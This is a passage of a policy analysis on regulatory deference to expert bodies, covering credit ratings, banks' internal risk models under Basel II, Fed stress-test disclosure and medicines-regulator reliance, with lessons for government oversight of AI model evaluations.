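If acquiring expertise lowers the committee's payoff by 0.07, the committee will acquire it only if the House gives up the right to amend its proposals. The House gains from giving up that right even when the reduction is small, because a committee that expects amendments has an incentive to be vague about what it knows, so that the House will move less far from the committee's preferred policy. But if that policy is more than about 0.2 away from the House's preferred policy, the House does better with no expert than with one whose proposals it can't amend.

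Aghion and Tirole's model has a similar effect, because an institute that expects the ministry to overrule it has less reason to investigate. The example at the start held e at 0.9 for simplicity. If the institute faced the same kind of costs as the ministry, e would equal 1 − E, and a ministry that raised E from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower e from 0.9 to 0.5. Neither body would know enough to decide in 25% of cases, up from 9%.

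This is a good argument against second-guessing everything an institute does, but it doesn't apply to every kind of checking. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. A ministry that checks whether the institute tested the right version is unlikely to discourage anyone. The ministry could do more harm by repeatedly rejecting the institute's ideas about which new dangers to look for.

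A government can also pay for expertise directly. Gilligan and Krehbiel mention that a parent body can subsidise a committee's research or appoint members whose views are closer to its own. The House did both for energy policy in the 1970s, while also restricting amendments. The British government has funded AISI without giving it any power over releases, so building it evidently did not require formal deference. Some staff may still have joined because they expected ministers to listen.

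Relins and Birks propose a national policing body with explicit authority to determine when police can use general-purpose AI responsibly. This would give experts more power than AISI has, but Parliament could limit that power and take it back. A ministry that gradually stops checking an institute's work gives the institute power without deciding how much it should have.

The argument for promising deference depends on how much testers care whether ministers follow their findings. If they care a lot, an institute that ministers often overrule should lose its best people or find fewer new problems. If its staff instead stay and keep finding problems, ministers can check its work more closely without losing much expertise.

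## What happened when bank supervisors relied on outside ratings and banks' own models?

Bank supervisors have relied on other people's judgements of risk since the 1930s. Whether borrowers repay often shows later how good those judgements were. American regulators wrote private credit ratings into their rules. Under an international agreement called Basel II, supervisors let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, later built its own models, which large banks have to accept.

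All these arrangements helped determine how much capital a bank needs. Capital is funding from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Banks generally find capital more expensive than borrowing, so they gain when somebody rates their assets as safer than they are.

### How credit ratings became law

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in the rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission tied the capital that stockbrokers had to hold to the ratings of agencies it recognised. In 2001 bank regulators adopted a rule that used ratings to set the capital banks had to hold against mortgage-backed securities, which pass payments from a pool of home loans to investors.

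Under that rule, a bank with $100 of ordinary home loans needed $4 of capital. If it sold them and bought $100 of AAA securities made from similar loans, it needed only $1.60. The lower requirement could be reasonable, because other investors take the early losses before holders of the AAA portion do. But it depended on the rating being right, and the rule did not require anyone to check. Rating agencies therefore gained real authority over part of bank capital, though regulators kept formal authority over all of it.

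Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the 2008 crash. The commission's final report found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) covers a wider group of securities made from pools of debt. Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of these securities in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been AAA.

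Some of these securities later paid in full despite being downgraded. But a bank that held $1.60 of capital against each $100 of them might not have enough to cover its losses if the ratings were even slightly wrong.

The inquiry concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies. Some surely did, but others may have privately doubted the ratings and bought the securities anyway, since the rule cut a bank's capital requirement whether or not the bank believed the rating. Purchases alone therefore don't show whether a buyer deferred to the agencies' judgment or took advantage of the rule.

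The agencies also had a reason to be generous, because the companies whose products they rated paid them. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. The subcommittee studied Moody's and Standard & Poor's and concluded that both had let Wall Street affect their analysis. It also released internal documents in which the agencies' staff had warned that the mortgage market was deteriorating (Insurance Journal, 2011). Some employees therefore knew of risks that the ratings did not reflect, so a lack of expertise does not fully explain the ratings, and regulators who used only the ratings did not benefit from that knowledge.

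The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to end regulators' reliance on credit ratings. Section 939A gave every federal agency a year to review its rules for references to ratings, and then required the agency to replace them with its own standard of creditworthiness. Banks must now judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to pay. For mortgage-backed securities, regulators replaced the rating with a formula whose inputs include how many of the loans are in arrears and how much loss other investors would take before the bank does.

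Banks can still consult ratings, so the law in effect lets them rely on the agencies but not defer to them. Relying without deferring is harder for a small bank where nobody can analyse a bond. The Act also covered only federal rules. Outside the United States, the simpler version of the Basel rules still lets banks use ratings to set capital for borrowers that have them. According to Insurance Journal, the Act also did little to change who pays the agencies. The Senate panel suggested that the Securities and Exchange Commission rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which would have given novices the kind of track record Goldman recommends.

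### Letting banks estimate their own risk

Under the first Basel agreement, of 1988, supervisors sorted assets into a few groups, each with a fixed risk weight. Nearly all loans to companies had the same weight, so a bank could earn more by making riskier loans without needing more capital. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks with good enough systems use their own models instead. The most important number in these models is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula turns this probability into a risk weight, and the bank needs capital worth 8% of the weighted amount.

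A bank that makes an unsecured €100 loan to a company needs €8 of capital under a fixed risk weight of 100%. If the bank's own model estimates a 0.38% chance of default, the risk weight is about 65% and the bank needs €5.19. But if the true chance is 0.54%, the bank should hold €6.09. An error of 0.16 percentage points, which would be hard for anyone to notice, lets the bank hold 90 cents less capital than it should.

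German supervisors examined each model before a bank could use it to calculate its capital requirements. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and it had to validate the model every year after that. Supervisors relied on the banks' models but kept formal authority, and they delayed models they found unsatisfactory.

Relying on banks' own models still led to problems. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's register of large loans to compare banks' estimates with actual outcomes from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample applied to use their own models, but they made about half of the loans.

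Their method uses the delay in moving loans to the new system. Supervisors could not examine every model at once, so each bank moved its loans one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. The bank still reported default probabilities for the loans that were waiting, but those numbers did not affect its capital. Banks could not move individual loans between portfolios to their own advantage.

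Suppose two of these banks lend to the same engineering company in the same year. One bank's loan is in a portfolio that has moved to the new system, and the other's is in a portfolio awaiting approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default within a year, so their estimates should be about the same, even if one loan is larger or has better collateral. But only the first bank can hold less capital by giving a low estimate. Across many such cases, the estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than those for loans in portfolios awaiting approval. The difference remained when Behn and colleagues controlled for how cautious each bank was in each year.

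The lower estimates were also less accurate. When estimates affected capital, they averaged 1.8%, while actual default rates ranged from 2.1% to 3.0% a year. When they did not affect capital, the same banks' estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. An earlier version of the study, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016), put the underprediction at 0.5 to 1 percentage point, which is a large share of a default rate of 2% or 3%.

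Banks underreported most where they gained most. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in a low estimate saves much more capital than the same cut in a high one. Behn and colleagues divided the loans into four equal groups by the bank's own estimate:

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100, using the estimate | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
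|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year, as did banks that depended more on lending for their income. The largest banks underreported less than the others did, even though they had the most resources for finding savings.

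The banks may have known that their models underestimated risk. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans whose estimates counted towards capital requirements and 7.9% on the others, which suggests that their lending staff had noticed the risk, though interest rates were available for only a small part of the sample. Behn and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation. A bank tends to win a customer when its model is more optimistic than its competitors' models, so it can accumulate loans with underestimated risk without anyone intending to mislead the supervisor. They think the interest rates point towards awareness, but the banks would be short of capital under either explanation.

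### Why the supervisors missed it

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in banks' default estimates for existing loans once those estimates started to affect capital. A supervisor who made this obvious check would have missed the problem, which was in new loans. Among loans under the new system, banks' estimates for those made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than their estimates for those made in the year before. Supervisors had approved models that worked on old loans, and the banks then used them to make different loans.

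The models supervisors relied on were also slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. A supervisor who tested only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly would have been impressed, even though the models' estimated probabilities of default were too low.

Supervisors would not have learned much by comparing each model's estimates with actual defaults. For a portfolio of 1,000 loans with the median estimate, the bank would predict about four defaults a year. Correcting for the bias raises that to about five, but the total often varies by two through chance alone. The researchers could pool nearly 238,000 loan records, whereas supervisors had to judge hundreds of models separately and did not see interest rates. Even competent, independent supervisors could therefore have missed the bias for years.

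*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) examines how a supervisor could tell honest mistakes in banks' risk models from strategic ones. Honest mistakes should not depend on how much a bank gains from them. In Colliard's theory, strategic ones should become more common when demand for loans rises or capital rules tighten. The German pattern looks more strategic by this standard, although the winner's curse could explain some of it.

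Colliard's preferred remedy is to penalise a bank when its losses are implausible under its own model. Supervisors have done this for trading risks since 1996. Banks forecast a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days, and if they exceed it too often, they need more capital. A year has about 250 trading days, so supervisors can detect an optimistic model within months. Credit models usually look a year ahead, so they give supervisors far fewer results to check.

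Penalties work even less well when models differ mainly in their predictions of rare disasters. A bank with an optimistic model may look fine until the disaster happens, and by then it may have failed and be unable to pay a penalty. Colliard mentions Goldman Sachs, whose models implied that each of several losses in a row in August 2007 should happen once in 10¹³⁵ years. The losses gave supervisors a reason to doubt the models, but they would have needed one before August.

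### The 72.5% floor

The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes these agreements, responded in December 2017 with an output floor. Banks can still use their own models, but the total risk-weighted assets they calculate can no longer fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. This limits how much the models can reduce a bank's capital requirement.

If the standard method requires €8 per €100 of loans, the floor is €5.80. A bank that made only the safest group of loans in the German study would have to raise its capital from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults imply. But the floor applies to a bank's loans as a whole. If half of the loans were in the safest group and half in the riskiest, the bank's models would require an average of €7.70, so the floor would have no effect, even though actual defaults imply €10.20.

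The floor also treats a bank with safe loans like one whose model understates its risk. Colliard argued in 2015 that this could backfire. Safe banks would have to lend less, which would push up interest rates on loans, and riskier banks would then gain more from understating their risk to lend. This theoretical result depends on banks choosing their models strategically. If the errors are unintentional, a floor is a more sensible protection.

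The floor is still being phased in. EU law set it at 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and it reaches 72.5% in 2030, with concessions for some kinds of loans until the end of 2032. Britain plans to start in January 2027. The United States already had a stricter limit, the Collins amendment to Dodd-Frank, which stops large banks from using models to go below the standard requirement. Researchers will have to wait years to repeat the German study on European banks under the full floor. The European Central Bank's supervision of the largest of these banks since 2014 will complicate the comparison.

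### When the supervisor owns the model

Every year the Fed estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. Since 2020, the result of this stress test has helped set each bank's capital requirement. Banks have their own models, but the Fed uses the estimate from its own. This removes the main problem in the German case, because the bank no longer supplies the estimate, but it means outsiders have to take the Fed's estimate largely on trust if they cannot see how its staff produced it.

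The Fed used to publish the recession scenario but not the full models. If a bank knew that the model underestimated losses on some kind of loan, it could make more of those loans and need less capital without being any safer. The Fed noted this concern when it consulted on disclosure, and the German evidence suggests it was right to take it seriously. Fed officials also worried about a "model monoculture", in which banks would copy the Fed's model and stop looking for risks it had missed, so their errors would be correlated.

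On the other hand, a hidden flaw in a single official model affects every large bank at once, and the people most likely to find it work outside the Fed. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), a board member supported disclosure because it would build confidence in the test's fairness and let the public suggest improvements. Secrecy also raises a question of due process, because banks had to obey a requirement based on calculations they could not examine. The GAO (2024), the US government's audit office, interviewed representatives of 12 banks, who generally liked recent changes to the tests, though some wanted more information.

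Legal arguments seem to have settled the matter before economic ones did. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comment on major changes, and it gave the law as the reason in the announcement's title, Federal Reserve's *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024). Banking groups sued that same month, arguing that the secret models violated due process and the statute on how agencies make rules. One plaintiff, quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, also complained that the tests raised the cost of credit, which is a more self-interested argument.

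In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's stress test results over two years. In October it proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on them and on the 2026 scenarios. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that the vote was 6 to 1 and that critics feared banks would game the test. While it considered the comments, the Fed ran the 2026 test mostly with the previous year's models and froze capital buffers until 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that banks' total capital fell less in the June test than in any since 2020. Because of the freeze, these results did not change any bank's capital requirement.

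The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6 to 1. According to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, it will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models, and it will average results over two years. Averaging will start in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has had a chance to comment on, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese financial news report. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two hypothetical market crashes, and only the one that causes the larger loss will count, which makes it harder to prepare for one particular crash.

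The Fed expects the changes to make capital requirements about 50% less volatile. If results varied randomly from year to year, a two-year average would halve the typical change, because each new result counts for only half and replaces the one from two years earlier. Averaging also delays the response to real changes in risk. If a bank's estimated loss of capital rises from 3% to 5% because it has taken more risk, its averaged result rises only to 4% in the first year.

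Fed officials do not expect the reforms to change overall capital requirements materially. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against them, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Both could be right, because requirements could stay the same for the assets banks hold today, then become too low as banks learn which assets have losses the models underestimate and buy more of them. The German study suggests a way to check for this. If banks are gaming the published models, the models should underestimate losses more for assets bought after publication than for those bought before.

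鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test, but a supervisor could more easily ignore a bad result. Preventing that is one reason to attach a capital requirement to the test.

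### How much of this was deference?

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak offers another explanation for supervisors' trust in banks. He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. This can happen without a bribe or the promise of a job, and regulators can sincerely believe they are protecting the public. Kwak thinks these influences matter more when an issue is too complicated to settle easily on its merits, as many questions in finance are.

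Cultural capture can look just like epistemic deference, because in both cases an official accepts a banker's view of a technical question. The difference is why the official thinks the banker knows better. An official who defers for good reasons should listen equally to an equally well-informed critic without money or prestige. This test is hard to apply to past cases because few critics had the same access to banks' data.

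Some failures had little to do with expertise. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission regards the Fed's failure to set prudent standards for mortgage lending as the prime example of ignored warnings. Seeing the danger in lending to people without checking their income doesn't require an advanced model. The Commission blames a widespread faith that markets would correct themselves and that financial firms could police themselves. This is closer to ideology than to deference, although an official who held that faith would have found it easier to trust banks' models.

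The inquiry's six Democratic appointees endorsed its report and its four Republican appointees dissented, so the report's emphasis on deregulation deserves more caution than its count of downgrades.

The inquiry counted $2.7 billion of reported federal lobbying by the financial sector from 1999 to 2008, but the total doesn't show how many decisions the lobbying changed. In the stress-test case, the pressure was public. The industry sued, and the Fed cited the legal climate as a reason for acting. Other factors may also explain the new rules, but the Fed did not adopt them out of a belief that the banks understood risk better than its own staff did.

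Deference probably explains more of the German case than capture does. Supervisors had to judge complicated models, and there were too few defaults to reveal a small bias. Behn and colleagues find the results consistent with either naive or captured supervisors. Large banks gained business from the reform, expanding their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard method, which fits capture. But officials later treated the understated risks as a serious flaw. In 2014 Jens Weidmann, then head of the German central bank, said that the Basel Committee wanted to reduce banks' leeway in weighting risk. That response makes it less likely that supervisors had knowingly favoured the banks.

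Credit rating agencies had a financial interest in generous ratings, some investors deferred to them, and many banks just responded to the rule's incentives. Better-informed regulators would have helped only if they had also changed the rule.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI companies now run many of the evaluations that outsiders rely on, much as banks supplied their own default estimates. The German study suggests that bias is most likely where a small difference in a result saves the company a lot. The EU Code of Practice's exemption from external evaluation is one such case, because it depends partly on a new model scoring no higher than an older one. A company whose new model scores slightly higher would gain from testing it a little less thoroughly, so the AI Office should look hardest at scores that only just qualify.

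Approving a developer's test method would not guarantee good results later either. German supervisors approved banks' models based on past loans, and the bias appeared in new ones. A test that worked on last year's AI models could fail on the next ones, especially if the developer had trained them with that test in mind. Evaluators may also be right that one model is more dangerous than another but still underestimate the danger of both.

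Several AI developers could make the German study's central comparison without waiting for a disaster, by running the same test on their own models and on each other's. If companies consistently found less danger in their own models than their competitors did, but agreed about everyone else's, self-interest would be a likely explanation. Competitors have an interest in finding fault, so a neutral evaluator's results would help show which side was biased. The developers would also have to give each other similar access to their models.

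Above all, AI evaluation lacks an observed default rate. Suppose evaluators say that each new model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the true chance could be 1%. The chance of seeing no catastrophe after 30 models is 86% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one. Regulators could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about whether the evaluators had underestimated the risk by half. Banks can learn from thousands of small defaults, but AI regulators cannot wait for enough catastrophes to calibrate a test. They can count smaller failures, such as broken safeguards, but these may not predict the larger ones.

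Most of the other differences make AI oversight harder. All banks had to estimate the same thing, a default within one year, while each AI company can define its own thresholds. Unlike bank supervisors, who could refuse a bank's model, AISI cannot refuse a developer's. The interest rates in the German study hinted at what banks really believed, and AI has no equally informative price, although insurance premiums might eventually provide one. Capital also absorbs some losses when a bank's estimate is wrong, whereas a company that has released a dangerous model's weights for anyone to download has no similar protection.

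Regulators could create an equivalent of the output floor without default rates by requiring certain safeguards for every model above a given size, whatever the results of the developer's own tests. As with banks, this would burden some safe models unnecessarily, and size is only a rough guide to danger. Regulators would have to choose the minimum without a record of losses to work from, but the Basel Committee also reached its 72.5% figure through a negotiated compromise.

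## What happened when medicines regulators relied on a leading agency?

Medicines regulators rely on each other openly and under written rules. A country with few specialists can approve a new drug largely because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has already reviewed it. This arrangement is closer to a ministry's reliance on an AI institute than the banking cases are, because the expert body is a public authority that does not sell the product it assesses.

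### The World Health Organization's rules

The definition of reliance that device regulators use, under which a relying regulator stays responsible for its own decision, comes from WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products*, guidance that the World Health Organization issued in 2021. WHO adds that reliance "does not imply dependence" and that a regulator who practises it is not outsourcing its authority. For a new medicine, it describes four ways to rely on another agency, from the least work to the most:

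1. The regulator checks that the product is the same one the other agency assessed, with the same ingredients, strength, manufacturing process and intended use. WHO wants regulators to do this whichever approach they choose.
2. The regulator checks that the other agency's conclusions apply locally. Patients may have different illnesses or take other medicines, and a drug that keeps well in Sweden may spoil in a hotter climate.
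3. The regulator makes its own shortened assessment of the data, with the other agency's report to hand.
4. Two or more regulators assess the drug together or divide the work between them.

A regulator that stops at the first step is responsible for a safety judgement it didn't make. WHO is right that the regulator keeps formal authority, since its own government and courts can hold it to account if the drug proves harmful. But it may have had no one on staff who could have spotted the harm.

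WHO's advice on expertise is less clear. It wants regulators to use reliance to build their own capacity, and ICMRA's *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance*, from a coalition that includes the FDA and the EMA, warns that reliance should not replace developing expertise. But the scientific skills WHO lists for regulators to maintain are those for work they do themselves, such as monitoring side effects. A regulator could follow that advice and still lose the staff who can assess clinical trials. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts a similar loss, because a regulator that can rely on a good reference agency has less reason to pay for such staff.

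WHO also encourages regulators to measure what reliance achieves, and suggests tracking costs saved, the number of products reaching the market, the time they take to get there, and the staff freed for riskier areas. None of these would measure whether regulators that rely on another agency approve more drugs that later prove useless or harmful.

### How much time reliance saves

WHO runs a procedure that gives regulators, mostly in poorer countries, unredacted assessments of products that it or a trusted agency has already reviewed. Participating regulators are expected to decide within 90 days. In a recent update on the version for diagnostic tests, WHO reported that countries had registered 38 products, taking an average of 71 days.

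South Africa is a better comparison because its regulator gave some applications a full review and others a shortened one during the same period. The regulator started work in 2018 with about 16,000 unfinished applications from its predecessor. In *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*, Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2023) studied a sample of the applications the regulator handled between August 2019 and December 2022. The shortened reviews drew on unredacted reports from foreign agencies.

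| What the regulator reviewed | Median days, full review | Median days, with reliance |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines: manufacturing data | 284 | 125 |
| New medicines: clinical data | 329 | 230 |
| New medicines: whole process to approval | 619 | 446 |
| Generic medicines: manufacturing data and equivalence to the original | 272 | 122 |

Reliance was therefore associated with a 28% shorter wait for a new medicine. Reliance may not have caused all of the difference, because an application qualified for the shorter review only if the company could supply a good enough foreign report, and companies with such reports may have had better paperwork in general. Regulator staff also co-wrote the study.

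Days saved are also a poor measure of labour saved. In the review of manufacturing data for new medicines, reliance saved 159 days, but 71 of those came from companies answering questions faster. The regulator had cleared its backlog by December 2022, but it had also received extra funding, tackled its staff shortage and simplified its checks on low-risk products. These figures therefore don't show how many assessors reliance replaced.

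In a pilot, AstraZeneca asked 21 regulators to rely on the EMA's review of a new use for one of its lung cancer drugs. Its staff report the results in *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* (Litsiou, Snow and colleagues, 2026). Nine regulators that formally took part and approved the new use during the pilot took 4.8 months on average, compared with their usual 7.8.

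Six other regulators received the same EMA documents without formally joining the pilot, and they saved even more time, about 5.5 months on average. Perhaps the documents mattered more than the pilot's timetable, or perhaps the "usual" times used for comparison were too high. Approval times also varied a lot. Oman approved the new use in a week, while Nigeria took four months longer than usual because audits were delaying all of its applications.

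Seven of the participating regulators approved without asking any questions. Litsiou and colleagues take this as agreement with the EMA, but the regulators may not have looked closely. Only Colombia's regulator asked for more clinical evidence. It wanted data on how long patients survived and took 24 months to approve the new use.

In *Reliance into Action*, Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 42 drug companies in 2023, and 86% named fewer questions from the relying regulator as a benefit of reliance. Only faster approval was named more often, at 95%. Fewer questions also benefit patients if the missing ones would have repeated what the EMA had already asked. But if one of them would have exposed a mistake, the relying regulator saves time and loses its chance to find that mistake.

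### Recognition in Latin America and the Caribbean

Some countries go further and accept foreign approvals almost automatically. Durán, Cañás and colleagues (2021), in *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products*, read the rules of 20 regulators covering 34 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Thirteen of the 20 either recognised a foreign approval without reviewing the clinical data or shortened their own review. All 13 trusted the FDA, the EMA and Canada's regulator. The other seven, including Brazil's and Chile's, did not allow reliance on foreign approvals for new drugs.

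Durán and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 80% of the new drugs Argentina approved in 2016 had first won approval from the EMA or the FDA and entered under the recognition rule.

They think that reliance can be good practice under three conditions:

- The trusted regulator bases its decisions on evidence of the highest quality and appraises it critically.
- The relying regulator adapts the decision to local circumstances.
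- The relying regulator has a strong team that can respond when new evidence contradicts the original assessment.

Otherwise, they warn, reliance can lead to "indiscriminate approval of products with unknown benefit". The last condition is the most awkward, because most of these countries adopted reliance on the grounds that they could not afford full reviews. A small team might still manage it, since following the news about approved drugs takes fewer people than reviewing every new one, but the team would need funding even in years when it finds nothing.

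Durán and colleagues base their doubts about the EMA and the FDA on other people's studies, mostly of cancer drugs, and did not appraise the evidence for any drug themselves. In one study, independent reviewers judged that up to 49% of the trials behind the EMA's approvals of new cancer drugs had a high risk of bias. In another, patients' responses to a drug were shorter in randomised trials than in non-randomised ones for 87% of the uses studied. These findings are a reason to worry that reliance spreads approvals based on weak evidence. They don't show how many ineffective drugs patients in Paraguay received because of reliance, since a full local review of the same trials might have led to the same approvals.

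The worry is greatest for accelerated approval, in which a regulator lets a drug on to the market based on early evidence and asks the company to confirm the benefit later. Twelve of the 13 regulators accepted such approvals from a trusted agency. Ecuador's did not, and it also required the active ingredient to be on the national list of essential medicines. The joint Caribbean system used a similar list to screen drugs, then gave its member states 60 days to confirm each approval.

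Reliance can also form chains. El Salvador's rules let its regulator rely on Mexico's, which can recognise an FDA approval. A medicine could then have three approvals although perhaps only one regulator had read the trials. Such chains are hard to detect because regulators' databases rarely identify the approvals that came through reliance. WHO recommends relying on the original assessment but allows exceptions.

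Durán and colleagues studied the rules as they stood in 2019 and 2020 but did not check how regulators applied them. Practice can differ a lot from the rules. Colombia's rules were among the most permissive, with a shortened review for drugs approved in any of 36 rich or middle-income countries. Yet Colombia's regulator was the one that asked AstraZeneca for survival data.

### What agreement with the FDA can and cannot prove

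Regulators in richer countries often approve the same drugs as the FDA, usually later. In *FDA first to global follow-on*, Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026) examined 36 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2019 and 2023, before any other agency had approved them. By January 2025 the EMA had approved 28, Australia's regulator 20 and Japan's 15. Two of the Australian approvals lacked public review documents, so Kim and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

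They placed each later approval on a six-level scale. They first checked whether the regulator had used its own expedited route, as the FDA had, or its standard one, and then whether it relied on the same main trials. If it did, they compared which patients each regulator counted, which measure of benefit it used, and when it stopped collecting results.

Suppose the FDA grants accelerated approval to a drug because tumours had shrunk in a third of patients by June. If Australia's regulator also uses its expedited route and looks at the same patients, measure and June results, its decision is level 1. If the EMA does the same but waits for the December results, its decision is level 2. If Japan's regulator grants standard approval after analysing only the trial's Japanese patients, its decision is level 5.

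| Level | Route | Main trials | Analysis | Europe (28) | Australia (18) | Japan (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expedited | Same | Same | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Expedited | Same | Differs in some way | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | Expedited | Different | Not compared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Standard | Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Standard | Same | Differs in some way | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | Standard | Different | Not compared | 4 | 2 | 4 |

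The Australian decisions matched the FDA's most closely, with full agreement in 5 of 18 cases. In Europe, 19 of 28 decisions were at level 2, and in Japan, 9 of 15 were at level 5. Regulators almost always used the same measure of benefit as the FDA, but they differed more on which patients they counted and which cut-off date they used. Among approvals based on the same trials, the EMA used a different cut-off date in 21 of 24 cases, usually a later one, and Japan's regulator counted different patients in 8 of 11.

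A higher level on the scale means a bigger difference from the FDA, but not necessarily a stricter review. Japan restricts its expedited route to certain kinds of drugs, so its regulator may have to use the standard route even when it fully agrees with the FDA. A standard approval is also more generous in one respect, because it is not temporary. At level 5, the regulator may have given a fuller approval than the FDA did on much the same early evidence.

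The five Australian cases at level 1 look most like deference. Kim and colleagues note that Australia has a scheme for using trusted foreign agencies' reviews, and that full agreement is consistent with direct reliance on the FDA's work. However, those five reviews took a median of 394 days, compared with 382 for the other Australian approvals, and copying the FDA's work should have been faster. Five cases are too few to show whether Australia deferred, and the review times include waiting for companies to reply.

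Regulators would often agree even if none of them ever read another's work. If two regulators each judge 90% of drugs correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 82 drugs out of 100, because both will be right on 81 and both wrong on one. A regulator that copied the other would agree on all 100, but a short run of agreements could easily occur in either case.

The difference is clearest in the drugs that the first regulator gets wrong. In this example, an independent second regulator would repeat only one of the first regulator's ten mistakes, while a copier would repeat them all. Researchers could therefore check which regulators had followed the FDA on drugs whose benefit companies later failed to confirm. Kim and colleagues excluded later withdrawals, so their data cannot be used for this check.

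Even repeated mistakes would not prove that regulators had deferred to the FDA. All four agencies assess trials that companies design and pay for, and 34 of the 39 main trials behind the FDA's approvals had no comparison group. If a trial made a weak drug look good, assessors in Canberra and Amsterdam could independently make the same mistake. To distinguish deference from independent error, researchers would need the regulators' internal files, which would show whether assessors had formed a view before they opened the FDA's report.

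Disagreement about details does not prove that two agencies decided independently either. The EMA may use later results only because they arrived during its longer review. An assessor could add six months of data to the file and still approve the drug mainly because the FDA had approved it.

Kim and colleagues also classified only approvals. By January 2025 the EMA had not approved 8 of the 36 drugs, and Japan's regulator had not approved 21. Some companies had probably never applied, while other applications may have been pending or rejected. The scale omits any outright rejections, which would be the strongest evidence that a regulator had judged for itself.

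### Regulators that judged for themselves

The most famous refusal to follow other countries involves thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company had sold since 1957. In September 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA to approve it. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA, could have treated the drug's use in many countries as evidence of safety, but she told the company that its safety data were inadequate. The law at the time let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so she had to keep objecting as the company sent more material.

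Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage on thalidomide. She asked the company about this, and later about the drug's safety in pregnancy. That November a West German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew it there. It had injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. Canada's regulator had allowed the drug in late 1960, and more than 100 Canadian children were born with injuries from it.

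Many of the countries selling thalidomide had no law requiring a regulator to review a drug's safety before it was sold, so its popularity abroad was weak evidence that it was safe, and Kelsey had not overruled a more expert agency. The case supports making a second assessment more than it supports ignoring good foreign reviews. It also shows that a quick decision can miss later evidence. A 90-day limit like WHO's would have expired in December 1960, before the letter about nerve damage appeared. But a modern reference agency would have demanded much better safety data, so relying on one today would be unlikely to repeat that particular disaster.

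Two Alzheimer's drugs provide a more recent test, because the FDA and the EMA had largely the same evidence and reached different decisions. Biogen stopped both of its main trials of aducanumab in 2019, when an early analysis predicted they would fail. A later analysis found that in one trial, but not the other, patients on a high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval, against its outside advisers' vote, because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, which seemed reasonably likely to help patients.

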